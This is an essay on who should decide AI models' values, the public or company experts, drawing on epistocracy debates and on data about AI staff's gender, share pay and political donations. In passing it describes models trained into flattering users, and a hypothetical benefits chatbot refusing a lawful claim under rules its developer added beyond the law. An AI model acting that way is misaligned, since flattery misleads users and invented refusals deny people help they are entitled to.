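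Suppose that many people in the invented country believe foreign aid takes up a quarter of the national budget, when it takes less than a hundredth, and so expect cuts in aid to pay for almost anything. This belief lowers a person's chance of judging a public question correctly by 10 percentage points. 80% of uninformed people hold it, and so do 20% of informed people, because the knowledge test does not ask about it. The belief therefore lowers the average chance of a correct judgment by 8 points among the uninformed and 2 points among the informed.

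| | Average chance of judging correctly | With the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| Not informed | 55% | 47% |
| Whole population | 54.25% | 48.05% |

Informed people now judge better, although their schooling and their assumption about savings haven't changed. If only they could vote, the average voter's chance of judging correctly would rise by only about 2.5 percentage points, because the average for the whole population already includes them.

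The effect on decisions could be much larger. If 10,000 people each have an independent 50.5% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each has a 48% chance, the majority will almost never be right. People who share a misconception tend to get the same questions wrong, however, so their votes are not independent and the real difference would probably be smaller.

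Enlightened-preference voting also looks better than before. If the survey still doesn't record who makes the assumption about savings, the simulated public judges correctly 50.5% of the time, which is now more often than the real public does. Adding a question about foreign aid to the test raises the figure to 52.5%, if the misconception and the assumption about savings are unrelated within each group. If the survey also recorded who makes that assumption, the figure would rise to 61.25%. In this example, the questions about people's backgrounds matter more than the extra test question.

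The new ranking is no firmer than the old one. If the misconception subtracted 4 points instead of 10, the uninformed would lead again, by 51.8% to 51.7%. They would also lead if only 40% of them held it. A critic of epistocracy could add another bad habit of the affluent, and a defender could add another popular mistake, so neither side can win the argument by only imagining such traits.

To break the tie, someone would have to measure how common each trait is in each group and how much it harms people's judgement. A survey could count the people who believe the false figure about foreign aid. Showing that the belief makes their judgement 10 points worse is much harder, because researchers would first need a list of public decisions whose right answers they already knew.

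## What the reply has to show when the experts work for AI companies

Politics has no agreed list of right answers against which to compare experts with voters. Kazeev and Phan (2026) claim in *Position* that part of such a list exists for AI systems. Nikita Kazeev works at the National University of Singapore and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan at the shopping company Shopee. They wrote for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect people's varied values, but they think making this the main goal would be dangerous. Like Brennan, whom they do not discuss, they treat the public's faults as a reason not to let its preferences decide.

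They accept that averaging human raters' scores hides disagreement. But they think a deeper problem is that people's preferences often help to keep their societies dysfunctional, even when those preferences are coherent and locally respectable. Where people can get jobs only through relatives, they learn to see favours for relatives as normal. A model that helps everyone ask for such favours makes the practice harder to end.

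Kazeev and Phan cite surveys from many countries. Typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

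Not all of these figures measure values. A Lebanese graduate who reports that connections decide who gets hired may hate the practice. The questions about bribes and punishing children do measure approval, but 30% is a minority. Some countries do have a majority. Kazeev and Phan also write that well over two billion adults live where most people reject homosexuality. They appear to have added up whole national populations, which would include the people who disagree with the majority.

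### A floor for every model

Kazeev and Phan want developers to train all models to a fixed floor of four commitments. They chose these because each has a benchmark other than public approval:

- Competence means solving the user's actual problem. Testers can check the outcome, such as whether a business plan produced a working business.
- Factual accuracy can be checked against reality, for example by scoring a model's forecasts.
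- Honesty means that a model does not assert what its own probability estimates indicate is false or misleading.
- Lawfulness means that a model does not help users pay bribes, fabricate evidence or evade the courts. The benchmark is how predictably and impartially officials apply the rules, and a particular law may still be unjust.

Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. It may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits, even if doing so would persuade more patients to take their pills. If it cannot help within these limits, it should refuse.

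Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want a lot of variety. A model should adapt its language, manners and assumptions about food to the user. It should also adapt its advice where populations differ and neither side breaches the floor, for instance on how to weigh economic growth against conservation, or how much a person should rely on family in old age. They think most everyday disagreements are of this kind.

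Much of their argument targets what people reward in the moment. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on ratings produces flattery. In a vote on a written text, people would say what they want in general, and they might well vote for the floor. One respondent in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) wanted a model never to recommend anything "underhanded, unfair or illegal". *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) predicts broad public support for adjusting a model's answers to make them accurate or safe, and less support for doing so to promote a vision of a better society. If that is right, the public and the experts may disagree mainly about where the floor ends and what lies above it.

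### Legitimacy and culture

One objection to the floor is that democratically negotiated rules have a legitimacy that principles chosen by specialists lack. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair process can still produce bad rules, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination that violated their own moral standards. They add that training on "aggregate preference" really means training on the preferences of whichever raters the company paid. A published floor would be easier to criticise. They want developers to publish each version with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

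Being able to challenge a rule gives the public less power than voting on it. Kazeev and Phan see no need for a new institution, because they think benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. They also describe debate about the floor's boundaries as work for "the alignment community". Specialists would therefore still decide which questions are open to the public.

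In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject simple preference matching, but they would give outsiders more power by having the people with a stake in each AI system agree on its norms. Kazeev and Phan worry that if some of these people accept bribery or discrimination, the negotiated norms could endorse it.

Another objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are themselves Western Enlightenment values. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition. But they argue that each of the four can be checked against something outside public opinion, whereas a rule about gender roles can only come from adding up what people prefer. They admit that relying on such benchmarks is also a choice made within a tradition, but reply that people who work on AI alignment already accept it in practice. That reply will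 not persuade anyone who doubts that those people should be deciding.

The floor also seems to require too little in some of the cases that Kazeev and Phan care about most. Accuracy prevents a model from calling homosexuality a disease, but it is less clear which of the four commitments would stop it from leaving same-sex couples out of its stories in countries where most people object to such couples. Parents may lawfully hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. A competent model could warn them about the harm, but when people disagree about which outcome matters, Kazeev and Phan themselves treat the choice as one of values. They seem to need a further commitment, such as equal respect for persons, to reach the results they want, and that commitment has no outside benchmark of the kind they require.

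*Justice After Identity* (2026) takes the milder view that human preferences are evidence about how AI should behave but not the final standard, so somebody needs a procedure for evaluating them. This view doesn't settle who should run the procedure.

### How the choice differs from an election

Brennan's proposals would give more power to people who know more about politics. AI companies hire mainly for technical skill, and nobody has to pass a test of moral or political judgement to work on a model. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum describe the expert approach as deferring to "normative experts", people who know what ought to be done. Anthropic's ethicists fit this description better than its engineers do. But in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel asks what criteria anyone would use to decide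 who the moral expert is. Gibbons, in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, concedes that political competence is much harder to test for if it means more than being well informed. If the staff's expertise is mostly technical, showing that the public judges badly does not show that the staff judge better.

Another difference is that an epistocrat in a democracy asks voters to give up power, while AI companies already have the power that supporters of public value-setting ask them to share.

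It is also unclear who the voters would be. A country has a register of citizens, but a model has users in many countries and affects people who never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord asks a chatbot to draft an eviction notice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. These groups may have different biases. Landlords and tenants, for example, could err in opposite directions about how often tenants fail to pay. Anyone who says that "the public" is biased, or who wants to put the public in charge, therefore has to say which public they mean.

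Steingrüber and Baum point out that the rules of a democratic procedure need justification too, since some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. Whoever chooses the group and words the questions also has some control over the answer. Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate society's combined values to bias the AI systems that follow them.

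Once companies have settled whom to consult, they can draw a random sample, pay people to take part and adjust for those who refuse, which an ordinary election cannot do. This largely removes the turnout problem that Brennan raises, because rich and middle-aged people would no longer count for more by voting more often. The adjustment works only for traits that the company records, and people without internet access are easy to miss. Even a perfect sample would reproduce any systematic bias in the public.

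People may also take more care when their mistakes affect them personally. *AI Risk and the Rational Voter* argues that nothing corrects irrational voters the way experience corrects a shopper choosing fruit. A user setting up their own assistant is more like the shopper, because they will notice if it keeps interrupting them, while someone answering a survey about everybody's assistant is more like the voter. A member of a 100-person assembly has far more influence than a voter in a national election, but still suffers only a small part of the harm from a bad decision. Evidence about voters may therefore apply better to some forms of public control than to others.

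### Whether Gibbons's argument protects the companies

Gibbons also doubts democratic reforms of the expert institutions that democracies already have, such as independent central banks, courts and the civil service. Making one of them more democratic could improve its decisions, but the people who gain power may have traits that cancel the benefit.

AI companies could use the argument, though he does not discuss them. Suppose a campaigner wants a random sample of users to decide how readily a model refuses medical questions, because users know what it is like to be ill without a doctor. The company could answer that users may also overrate their ability to spot bad advice. Unless the campaigner has evidence about how these users would decide, the argument gives her no reason to expect better decisions from them.

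This defends the companies only against the claim that public control would be more accurate. The campaigner could still argue that users are entitled to a say. Gibbons accepts that democratic institutions may be valuable in themselves, but thinks good results can sometimes outweigh this value, especially when expert control is necessary to prevent something very bad. A company could make that case much more easily for its rules on biological weapons than for its rules on how a model discusses abortion.

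The argument also favours whatever arrangement already exists, which Gibbons acknowledges and finds uncomfortable. For AI, the existing arrangement is often unclear. OpenAI, for example, replaced one version of its Model Spec after about ten weeks. When a company first lets a model spend users' money, it has no established practice for the public to disrupt, so neither side has the advantage of already being in place.

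To show that expert institutions can work, Gibbons cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that more independent central banks deliver lower inflation and steadier growth. Jones makes similar arguments about appointed judges and city treasurers, so expert institutions are not untried. But researchers can compare central banks because some are more independent than others, and almost everybody dislikes high inflation. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final text of their behaviour documents to people inside the company, so comparing the two would reveal little about public control. Their users also disagree about what a good result would be. A central bank works under laws that a parliament can change, and it does not compete for customers.

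Gibbons writes in a footnote that Jones's evidence gives little support to bolder schemes, such as exams for voters. He also argues that the success of one institution cannot show that giving power to a different group, in a different setting, would improve decisions. He makes this point against people who cite the general success of democracy to support a particular reform, but it applies equally to a company that cites the success of central banks.

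AI companies could gather better evidence than governments, which cannot repeat the same decade with different voters and compare the results. A company can train two copies of a model, one on a text written by its staff and one on a text written by a random sample of the people affected, and then count the false statements and dangerous answers each produces. These counts would help with the parts of the choice that have a benchmark.

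### What a defender of the companies must establish

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts and the public could share the work. Deciding how a model should behave involves finding the reasons that matter, judging how strong each one is and combining them into a verdict. The public could list the reasons, for example, and experts could add any that it missed. The reply from public bias may therefore succeed for one part of a decision and fail for another. For each part that a defender of the companies wants to keep in expert hands, the defender has to show that:

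- A named group of people, and not just "the public", makes a shared mistake about the matter, judged by a benchmark that both sides can accept.
- The mistake changes how these people want the model to behave. Many people have false beliefs that make no difference to the choice.
- The staff who would otherwise decide do better on the same matter, after allowing for their own background, their employer's interests and any shares they own. Steingrüber and Baum put a similar burden on supporters of public value-setting, who must estimate the risk that the experts are biased and show that their own approach avoids it.
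- The mistake would survive a reasonable attempt to correct it, such as giving a random sample balanced information and time to discuss it.
- Leaving the decision to staff would not simply move the harm to people whom they overlook, such as minorities, foreigners or people not yet born.
- The improvement is large enough to outweigh whatever claim people have to a say in systems that affect them.

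## Arguments for public control that do not assume the public is right

People can be entitled to make a decision even when someone else would make it better. A patient, for example, may refuse an operation that every surgeon in the hospital recommends. Some supporters of public value-setting think people have a similar claim over the AI systems that affect them. If so, a company would have no right to decide alone even if it proved that its staff were less biased than the public. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) lists common grounds of this kind for democracy: it can make the use of power legitimate, reflect people's equal moral standing and prevent domination.

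### The gap that moral uncertainty leaves

Steingrüber and Baum argue that no company can show a user who complains about a refusal that the refusal was correct. A company with no moral doubts could do so, and the refusal would then be more than the company's whim. But reasonable people disagree about which reasons matter to a choice and how strong they are, and Steingrüber and Baum think the rational response is to be unsure. They add that there may be no right answers about what to do, that the answers may differ from one group to another, and that people may have no reliable way of finding them.

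The uncertainty extends beyond morality, because a model also has to take account of law and manners. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally harmless but illegal. People disagree about whether a legal or social rule can ever outweigh a moral reason.

Steingrüber and Baum call the missing proof a "justificatory gap". Democratic approaches try to fill it with the political justification that everyone the rule affects had a say in it. This does not require the public to be right. Someone who argues from uncertainty would find it awkward to add that large majorities tend to find the truth, because that assumes there is a truth to find.

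Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, also start from the fact that people disagree. Two popular views are that an AI system should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance to a system that works in many settings and for several parties. If a landlord and a tenant both ask an assistant to settle a quarrel over a deposit, the instruction to be helpful does not specify whom to help. Gabriel and Keeling also think both views neglect the need to justify an AI system to the people its actions influence. They want the principles to be chosen through fair processes. Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones.

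A process can be fair without being a vote. Arbitrators and courts claim to be fair, and few of them ask the public to decide. The argument from fairness works well against staff who write their own convictions into a model, but it supports public control only if no process run by specialists would be fair enough.

### Authority and coercion

Gabriel and Keeling warn that aligning AI with one moral scheme could lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". Steingrüber and Baum consider two possible explanations of what would be wrong with this. A person with authority can give others reasons to act by issuing a command, as a teacher does with pupils, while a person with coercive power can stop others from doing what they want, as a police officer does. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry because AI systems seldom issue commands. For example, a self-driving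 car with a built-in speed limit makes its passenger travel more slowly without ordering them to slow down.

They list four things that a supporter of public value-setting must show before this worry favours the public over the experts:

1. The people who choose an AI system's rules can coerce its users through them.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
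4. An expert approach could not prevent the unjustified coercion.

Two hypothetical chatbots show why it matters whether people can stop using a system. The first, an example from Steingrüber and Baum, is a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. It has several competitors, and a user can cancel it in a minute. The second is the only way to claim unemployment benefit, because the government has closed its offices and telephone lines. Its developer values full disclosure more than privacy, so the chatbot refuses to file a claim unless the applicant lists small gifts from relatives, although the law does not require this.

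On the first condition, Steingrüber and Baum argue that whoever wrote the rules would be the coercer, using the AI system as an instrument. They compare this to an abusive partner who controls someone's bank account. But the meat-eater can switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, and is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. The benefit claimant has to reveal the gifts or go without the money. Many real cases fall between these two. A user may have years of files and habits tied up in one assistant, which makes leaving possible but difficult. Having several assistants to choose from also doesn't help if they all refuse to buy meat.

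The second condition is not a problem for the shopping assistant, since there is no coercion to justify. For the benefits chatbot, a supporter of public control can say that coercion is wrong unless somebody justifies it. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that we are deeply uncertain about right and wrong. In response, Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people may be surer that coercion needs a justification than they are about most other moral questions.

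The company might answer with a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. Under this rule, for each possible action, the company multiplies its confidence in each moral view by how good the action is according to that view, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.

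Suppose the staff are 80% confident that privacy matters more here and 20% confident that filing an incomplete claim is a serious wrong. The privacy view gives filing a score of 5 and refusing a score of −3. The disclosure view gives filing −40 and refusing 0. Then:

- Filing scores (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × −40) = −4.
- Refusing scores (0.8 × −3) + (0.2 × 0) = −2.4.

Under the rule, the company should refuse, although its staff think the privacy view is four times as likely to be right. If they had been only 10% confident in the disclosure view, filing would have scored 0.5 and refusing −2.7, so the chatbot would have filed the claim. The rule makes the staff's reasoning orderly, but they still choose the numbers, and a claimant can reasonably ask why their figures should count rather than hers.

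The third condition is hard to meet even for the benefits chatbot. Besides the problem of justifying the voting rules, Steingrüber and Baum worry that everyone would agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". Claimants and taxpayers might all accept that honesty and privacy matter and still disagree about whether to ask about the gifts. If a majority decides, the losers must live with a rule they reject. A supporter of democracy can answer that the losers still had as much power over the result as anybody else, which they would not have if a company imposed the rule. But this answer works only if an equal share of power is enough to justify coercion.

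Experts have an easy remedy for the fourth condition. The government could reopen its offices, or let claimants choose between several chatbots with different rules. Specialists could still write all the rules, but nobody would have to obey any particular set. The worry about coercion therefore supports breaking up monopolies at least as strongly as it supports giving the public a vote. Steingrüber and Baum want any division of work between experts and the public to include safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems whose values are too similar.

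Letting people switch to another model is not a remedy for every rule. A refusal to help with biological weapons protects people only if every capable model refuses, so the companies have to make sure nobody can get that help elsewhere. They need another justification for this coercion, and an obvious one is the danger to other people.

Being able to leave also doesn't help people who were never users. If an employer uses a model to reject job applications, the applicants cannot switch to a different model. Steingrüber and Baum test whether users are coerced, whereas Gabriel and Keeling want a justification for everyone whom the system influences. Philosophers in the republican tradition would add that one person can dominate another without interfering, just by being free to interfere at will. A user who likes today's shopping assistant still depends on staff who could change its rules next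 month, though being able to leave easily makes this dependence much less serious.

### A people's own moral record

The philosopher Sean Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, considers rule by an AI system that is more likely to decide correctly than any human being or group. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, do not apply to this kind of rule. He still objects to it, arguing that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

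Suppose that citizens argue for thirty years about the death penalty and finally vote to abolish it. They can be proud of having done this together. If a flawless machine had abolished it on the first day, the law would be the same, but the citizens could take no credit for it. But the prisoners executed during those thirty years would have been spared. Letting citizens decide moral questions gives them a chance to achieve something, but they may also fail, and the people harmed by the failure are often not the people who were deciding.

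Donahue writes about government, and his objection applies less directly to AI companies. If staff decide how a chatbot discusses abortion, citizens can still argue about abortion and vote on the law. They would lose much more if officials let a model whose values the staff had chosen decide the law. The users of one chatbot in dozens of countries also may not form a people with a shared moral record. The objection gives a reason to keep some important decisions under public control, but it does not show that the public must write a whole behaviour document.

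If it matters that people decide for themselves, an accurate prediction of their views cannot replace their decision. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) reviews projects in which language models summarise people's opinions, propose compromises or stand in for individual voters. In one project, researchers used GPT-4 to write statements representing a group's opinions, and 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

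Lazar and Manuali argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable apart from their results, and that nobody should automate them. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them to strengthen informal public debate instead. The same reasoning counts against Brennan's enlightened-preference voting, which also replaces a choice with a calculation.

### The right to competent decisions

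Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, denies that anyone has a basic right to help decide for everybody else, as voters do. This is a strong reply to the comparison with patients, because a patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself. A user who sets the tone of their own assistant is like the patient, but a user who votes on the rules for everyone's assistant exercises power over strangers, who may ask whether the voter took any care.

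Brennan's competence principle applies to decisions that take away people's life, liberty or property, or significantly change their prospects, by force or the threat of force. Under the principle, imposing such a decision is unjust if the people who made it are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made it in an incompetent or unreasonable way. He imagines a doctor who consults a witch doctor about a case of bronchitis. The witch doctor throws alphabet soup into burning fat, and the letters happen to spell the name of a drug. Prescribing it is wrong even if it is the right drug, because the method exposed the patient to a serious risk. Like the arguments for a say, the principle does not depend on whose answer proves correct, because it concerns how people decide.

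Brennan's principle rules out incompetent experts as well as an incompetent public. He applies it to police officers, judges, bureaucrats and politicians as well as to voters. He also accepts Estlund's warning against the "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that knowing more entitles a person to rule. A nutritionist who knows which diet is best for you has no right to force you to follow it. Brennan says his principle avoids the fallacy because it only disqualifies people from power and does not entitle anyone to it. If a company proved that the public was incompetent to choose a model's values, it would still have to show that its own staff were competent, and then give a further reason for putting them in charge.

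The principle also applies to each decision separately. A jury that has judged many cases well is still not entitled to impose a careless verdict in the next one. Likewise, a company could not defend a rule its staff wrote in a hurry by pointing to the care they took over the rest of the document.

The principle covers only high-stakes decisions imposed by force, so it does not apply to the shopping assistant. It plausibly covers the benefits chatbot, since the state enforces the arrangement and a claimant's rent may depend on it. The claimant's lack of any alternative therefore strengthens both the demand that she have a say and the demand that whoever decides be competent.

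These demands are easier to reconcile than Brennan's argument for restricting the vote suggests. He compares voters to juries, and he notes that American courts draw potential jurors at random and remove some for bias or incompetence. A random group of claimants and taxpayers who spent several days hearing evidence about the disclosure rule would resemble a careful jury, unlike thousands of people answering an online poll in thirty seconds. The group would not have to prove that its values were correct, because Brennan does not require morally reasonable people to have correct moral beliefs.

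He also concedes, for the sake of argument, that an exam for voters would be unjust, since reasonable people could object wherever the line was drawn. He thinks it would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, and much less unjust than enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. But a seventeen-year-old only has to wait, and a citizen who fails Brennan's exam can study and try again, while a claimant who wants a vote on the chatbot's rules can get one only by working for the company.

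### When good results outweigh a say

Gibbons uses an extreme case to defend his view that good results can outweigh the value of having a say. If having a say always mattered more than good results, people would have to prefer a democratic procedure that reliably led to catastrophe over an undemocratic one that reliably led to good results. He notes that almost all theories of democracy allow undemocratic decisions when these are necessary to prevent a sufficiently bad outcome. He admits that reasonable people will disagree about how much better the results must be to justify an undemocratic procedure.

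This convincingly answers anyone who thinks a right to a say is absolute. His advice to be cautious about replacing expert institutions is harder to apply, because it holds whenever we cannot rule out that the experts are needed to prevent such an outcome. Almost nobody can rule that out for any institution, and nobody can also rule out that leaving a company's staff in charge will end badly. The advice is useful only if somebody can describe the disaster and explain how the experts would prevent it. It is hard to imagine such a disaster in the case of the disclosure rule. If the public chose badly, some claimants would reveal more than they should, or the state would pay out a little too much, and either mistake could be corrected the following year.

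## Evidence on the biases and interests of AI company staff

No public dataset seems to record the class, nationality, politics or shareholdings of the people who write OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The available evidence covers wider groups: AI researchers in general, employees who donate to politicians, and technology founders. It bears on whether staff might skew a model's values through unusual backgrounds, a financial interest in certain choices, or a shared professional outlook.

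### Gender, education and nationality

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data on people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. In 2025 there were about 220,500 of them in the United States, and roughly 28% were women. In Brazil, South Korea and Japan, more than 80% were men. The gender ratio has stayed flat in almost every country since 2010. Of those in the United States, 42% had a doctorate and another 34% had a master's degree. About one in 700 is listed with high school as their highest level of education.

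Other counts differ because they cover different people. WomenTech Network, which compiles such statistics, reports that women were 34.3% of American AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2025. Women were 26% of new hires in American AI roles that year, compared with half of new hires in other jobs.

Most of these people have no part in choosing a chatbot's values. Universities produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications whose origin Stanford HAI could identify, and companies produced about 11%. The figures therefore describe AI companies' recruiting pool better than the companies themselves, and they are an even weaker guide to the few people who write down a chatbot's values. Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution, for example, is a woman with a background in philosophy.

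Nationality is even harder to assess. Stanford HAI counts people by the country they work in and tracks their moves between countries, but it doesn't report their citizenship. Citizenship might also be a poor guide to people's biases, since a team in San Francisco could include people born in ten countries who all went to American graduate schools and now live in the same few neighbourhoods.

A gender gap could affect how readily a model helps a user find out where a former partner lives. The user may need to serve court papers or may be a stalker. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of women and 50% of men want the model to refuse unless the user gives a good reason. In a population that is half female, 60% want this stricter rule. In a group that is 28% female, 55.6% do. The stricter rule would win either way. The smaller share of women would change the result only if opinion were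 close to evenly divided.

But counting votes may understate the problem. A small team may not include anyone who has had to move house to escape a former partner, and one such person could change the minds of everyone else in the meeting. No study shows that the make-up of a company's staff has affected its rules on this or any similar question.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to testing the idea. It surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about AI systems that might one day have subjective experiences. The AI researchers said what rights and protections such systems should have, and whose welfare deserves protection for its own sake. The paper then tested whether age, gender, religiosity, left-right politics and use of generative AI predicted these views.

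In the public sample, women gave more weight than men to the public's opinions and to those of AI ethicists. Older people gave more weight to technical AI experts and less to philosophers of mind. If the same gender difference exists inside AI companies, a mostly male staff might be less inclined to consult the public. But the survey measured opinions. Even if gender and opinion were linked among AI researchers, that would not show that any company had trained its model differently because of it.

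### Pay in shares

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). The total was 46.2% of the company's revenue. The average for 18 large technology companies was about 6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. NCEO, an organisation concerned with employee ownership, warns that such averages can hide large differences between employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for example, holds no shares. The figures don't show how much the people who write the Model Spec own.

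Owning shares could lead employees to make a model flatter users more or encourage them to keep talking, since heavier use may make the company more valuable. But an employee would gain little from any one rule. Fortune gives OpenAI's valuation as $830 billion. If a more flattering model raised that by 0.1%, an employee with $1.5 million in shares would gain $1,500, while the company would gain $830 million. Managers who set targets for the whole company therefore have a much stronger reason to want the flattering model than the employee who drafts the rule. Shares can also encourage caution, because a scandal over a harmful answer could lower their price.

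No study links employees' shareholdings to the rules they write. The clearest sign of financial interest is in the October 2025 Model Spec, which includes the goal of protecting OpenAI itself. This is the employer's interest, which staff must serve even if they own no shares.

Caplan argues that material self-interest is generally a poor predictor of people's political opinions. If this is true of AI staff, their shares may affect their views less than you might expect from their value.

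For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) tried to survey 4,245 technology founders and chief executives in February 2017 and received 691 responses (16%). They analysed the 603 respondents who were US citizens or residents, most of whom were millionaires. Of these, three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, which many of them would have had to pay, had the support of 83%.

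The founders' views on regulation were closest to those of Republican donors. Of the founders, 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence. These policies would suit most employers, so Broockman and colleagues looked for ways to tell whether the founders supported them out of principle or self-interest.

In one experiment, some founders were asked about Uber raising its fares when demand is high, and 93% thought it was fair. Others were asked about florists raising their prices on a holiday, and 96% thought that was fair, even though the founders had no stake in flowers. Among Democrats in the general public, 61% thought the florists were being unfair.

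The founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies, by about the same margin as for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. Broockman and colleagues conclude that part of this opposition comes from a favourable view of markets, over and above the founders' financial interests. Broockman nevertheless told Stanford Graduate School of Business he was sure that self-interest explained at least some of their views.

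This evidence is nearly ten years old and concerns founders' opinions about government. It may also understate how much financial interest influences people who write rules. A voter who supports a tax on himself gives up almost nothing, because his vote will almost never decide whether the tax passes. Broockman and colleagues similarly note that even people with a strong financial interest may prefer to act on their values when they are unlikely to affect the outcome. An employee drafting a behaviour document is quite likely to affect the outcome, so following her principles could cost her employer a significant amount of money.

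### Staff who oppose their leaders

Political donations are stronger evidence than opinions, because donors spend their own money. In the 2026 US elections, AI companies and their leaders have taken different sides. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic calls for stricter rules and supports state laws too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour more regulation. It targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had championed an AI safety law in New York, and a sister group spent $6 million against him.

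Some OpenAI employees donated to the other side. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that examined federal filings up to June 2026, 16 of them gave a total of $86,000 directly to Bores. One gave $200,000 to a group supporting him, and two gave $205,000 to another. Seventeen gave money to Scott Wiener, a Californian candidate. OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed his earlier bill to regulate AI labs.

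At a meeting in May, staff also challenged Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with Leading the Future (Inc., 2026). OpenAI later said that Brockman had donated to the group personally and that the company did not control it. Strictly speaking, then, the employees opposed their president's political project, not company policy, but they still supported regulation that the company's leaders did not want.

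The sixteen donors are 0.4% of a workforce of 4,000. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appear to work in areas related to safety, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The filings also leave out most small donors, and US law bars foreign citizens from donating unless they are permanent residents. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these donors have strong opinions, money to give and presumably secure jobs. Employees with weaker opinions, less money and less secure jobs may keep quiet. The donations show that owning shares in an AI company doesn't force people to support whatever its leaders want, but they can't show how common such independence is.

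Anthropic's staff have given more, but mostly to causes their employer also supports. Five of them gave $2.2 million to Public First, a group that supports AI safety rules, and their chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) adds that Anthropic itself had given $20 million to an affiliated organisation, and Transformer later put the company's total at $40 million. These employees may want strict rules even if the rules cost them money. But strict rules might also help a company that sells itself on safety, in which case the employees could act on principle and still benefit financially. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

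Other employees have objected by leaving. Mission Local reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned publicly in July 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon. Jan Leike left OpenAI after expressing concern that it cared more about "shiny products" than about safety, and seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. All of them put their convictions ahead of their jobs, but when such people leave, the staff who remain to write the rules are on average less likely to object, so resignations can make a company's culture more uniform.

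### Shared professional culture

People in an industry may think alike because they thought alike before they joined it. Broockman and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2018, when they gave their survey to students at Stanford University, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students supported regulation less than biology students did, although both groups were otherwise liberal. The computer science students had no companies to protect yet, but some may already have been thinking about their future careers.

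AI staff who donate to politicians lean strongly towards the Democrats. In the second quarter of 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI gave $2.02 million to Democrats and $274,000 to Republicans, according to federal records summarised in *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, an article in the conservative Western Journal. A few large gifts strongly affect the totals. One researcher's $500,000 gift to a group backing Bores made up about 31% of the money from Anthropic's staff, and without it the Democratic share at Anthropic would fall from 69% to about 55%. Some donors may also have cared more about AI regulation than about party.

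These politics could affect how a model describes a disputed policy such as gun control. The same article reports scores from The Neutrality Project, which asked AI models political survey questions. A score near zero is neutral, and a more negative score is further to the left.

| Company | Share of staff donations going to Democrats | Model tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.46 |
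| Google | 72% | Gemma 3 27B | −0.56 |
| Anthropic | 69% | Claude Fable 5 | −0.48 |
| Meta | just over 65% | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.55 |
| xAI | 63% | Grok 4.5 | −0.02 |

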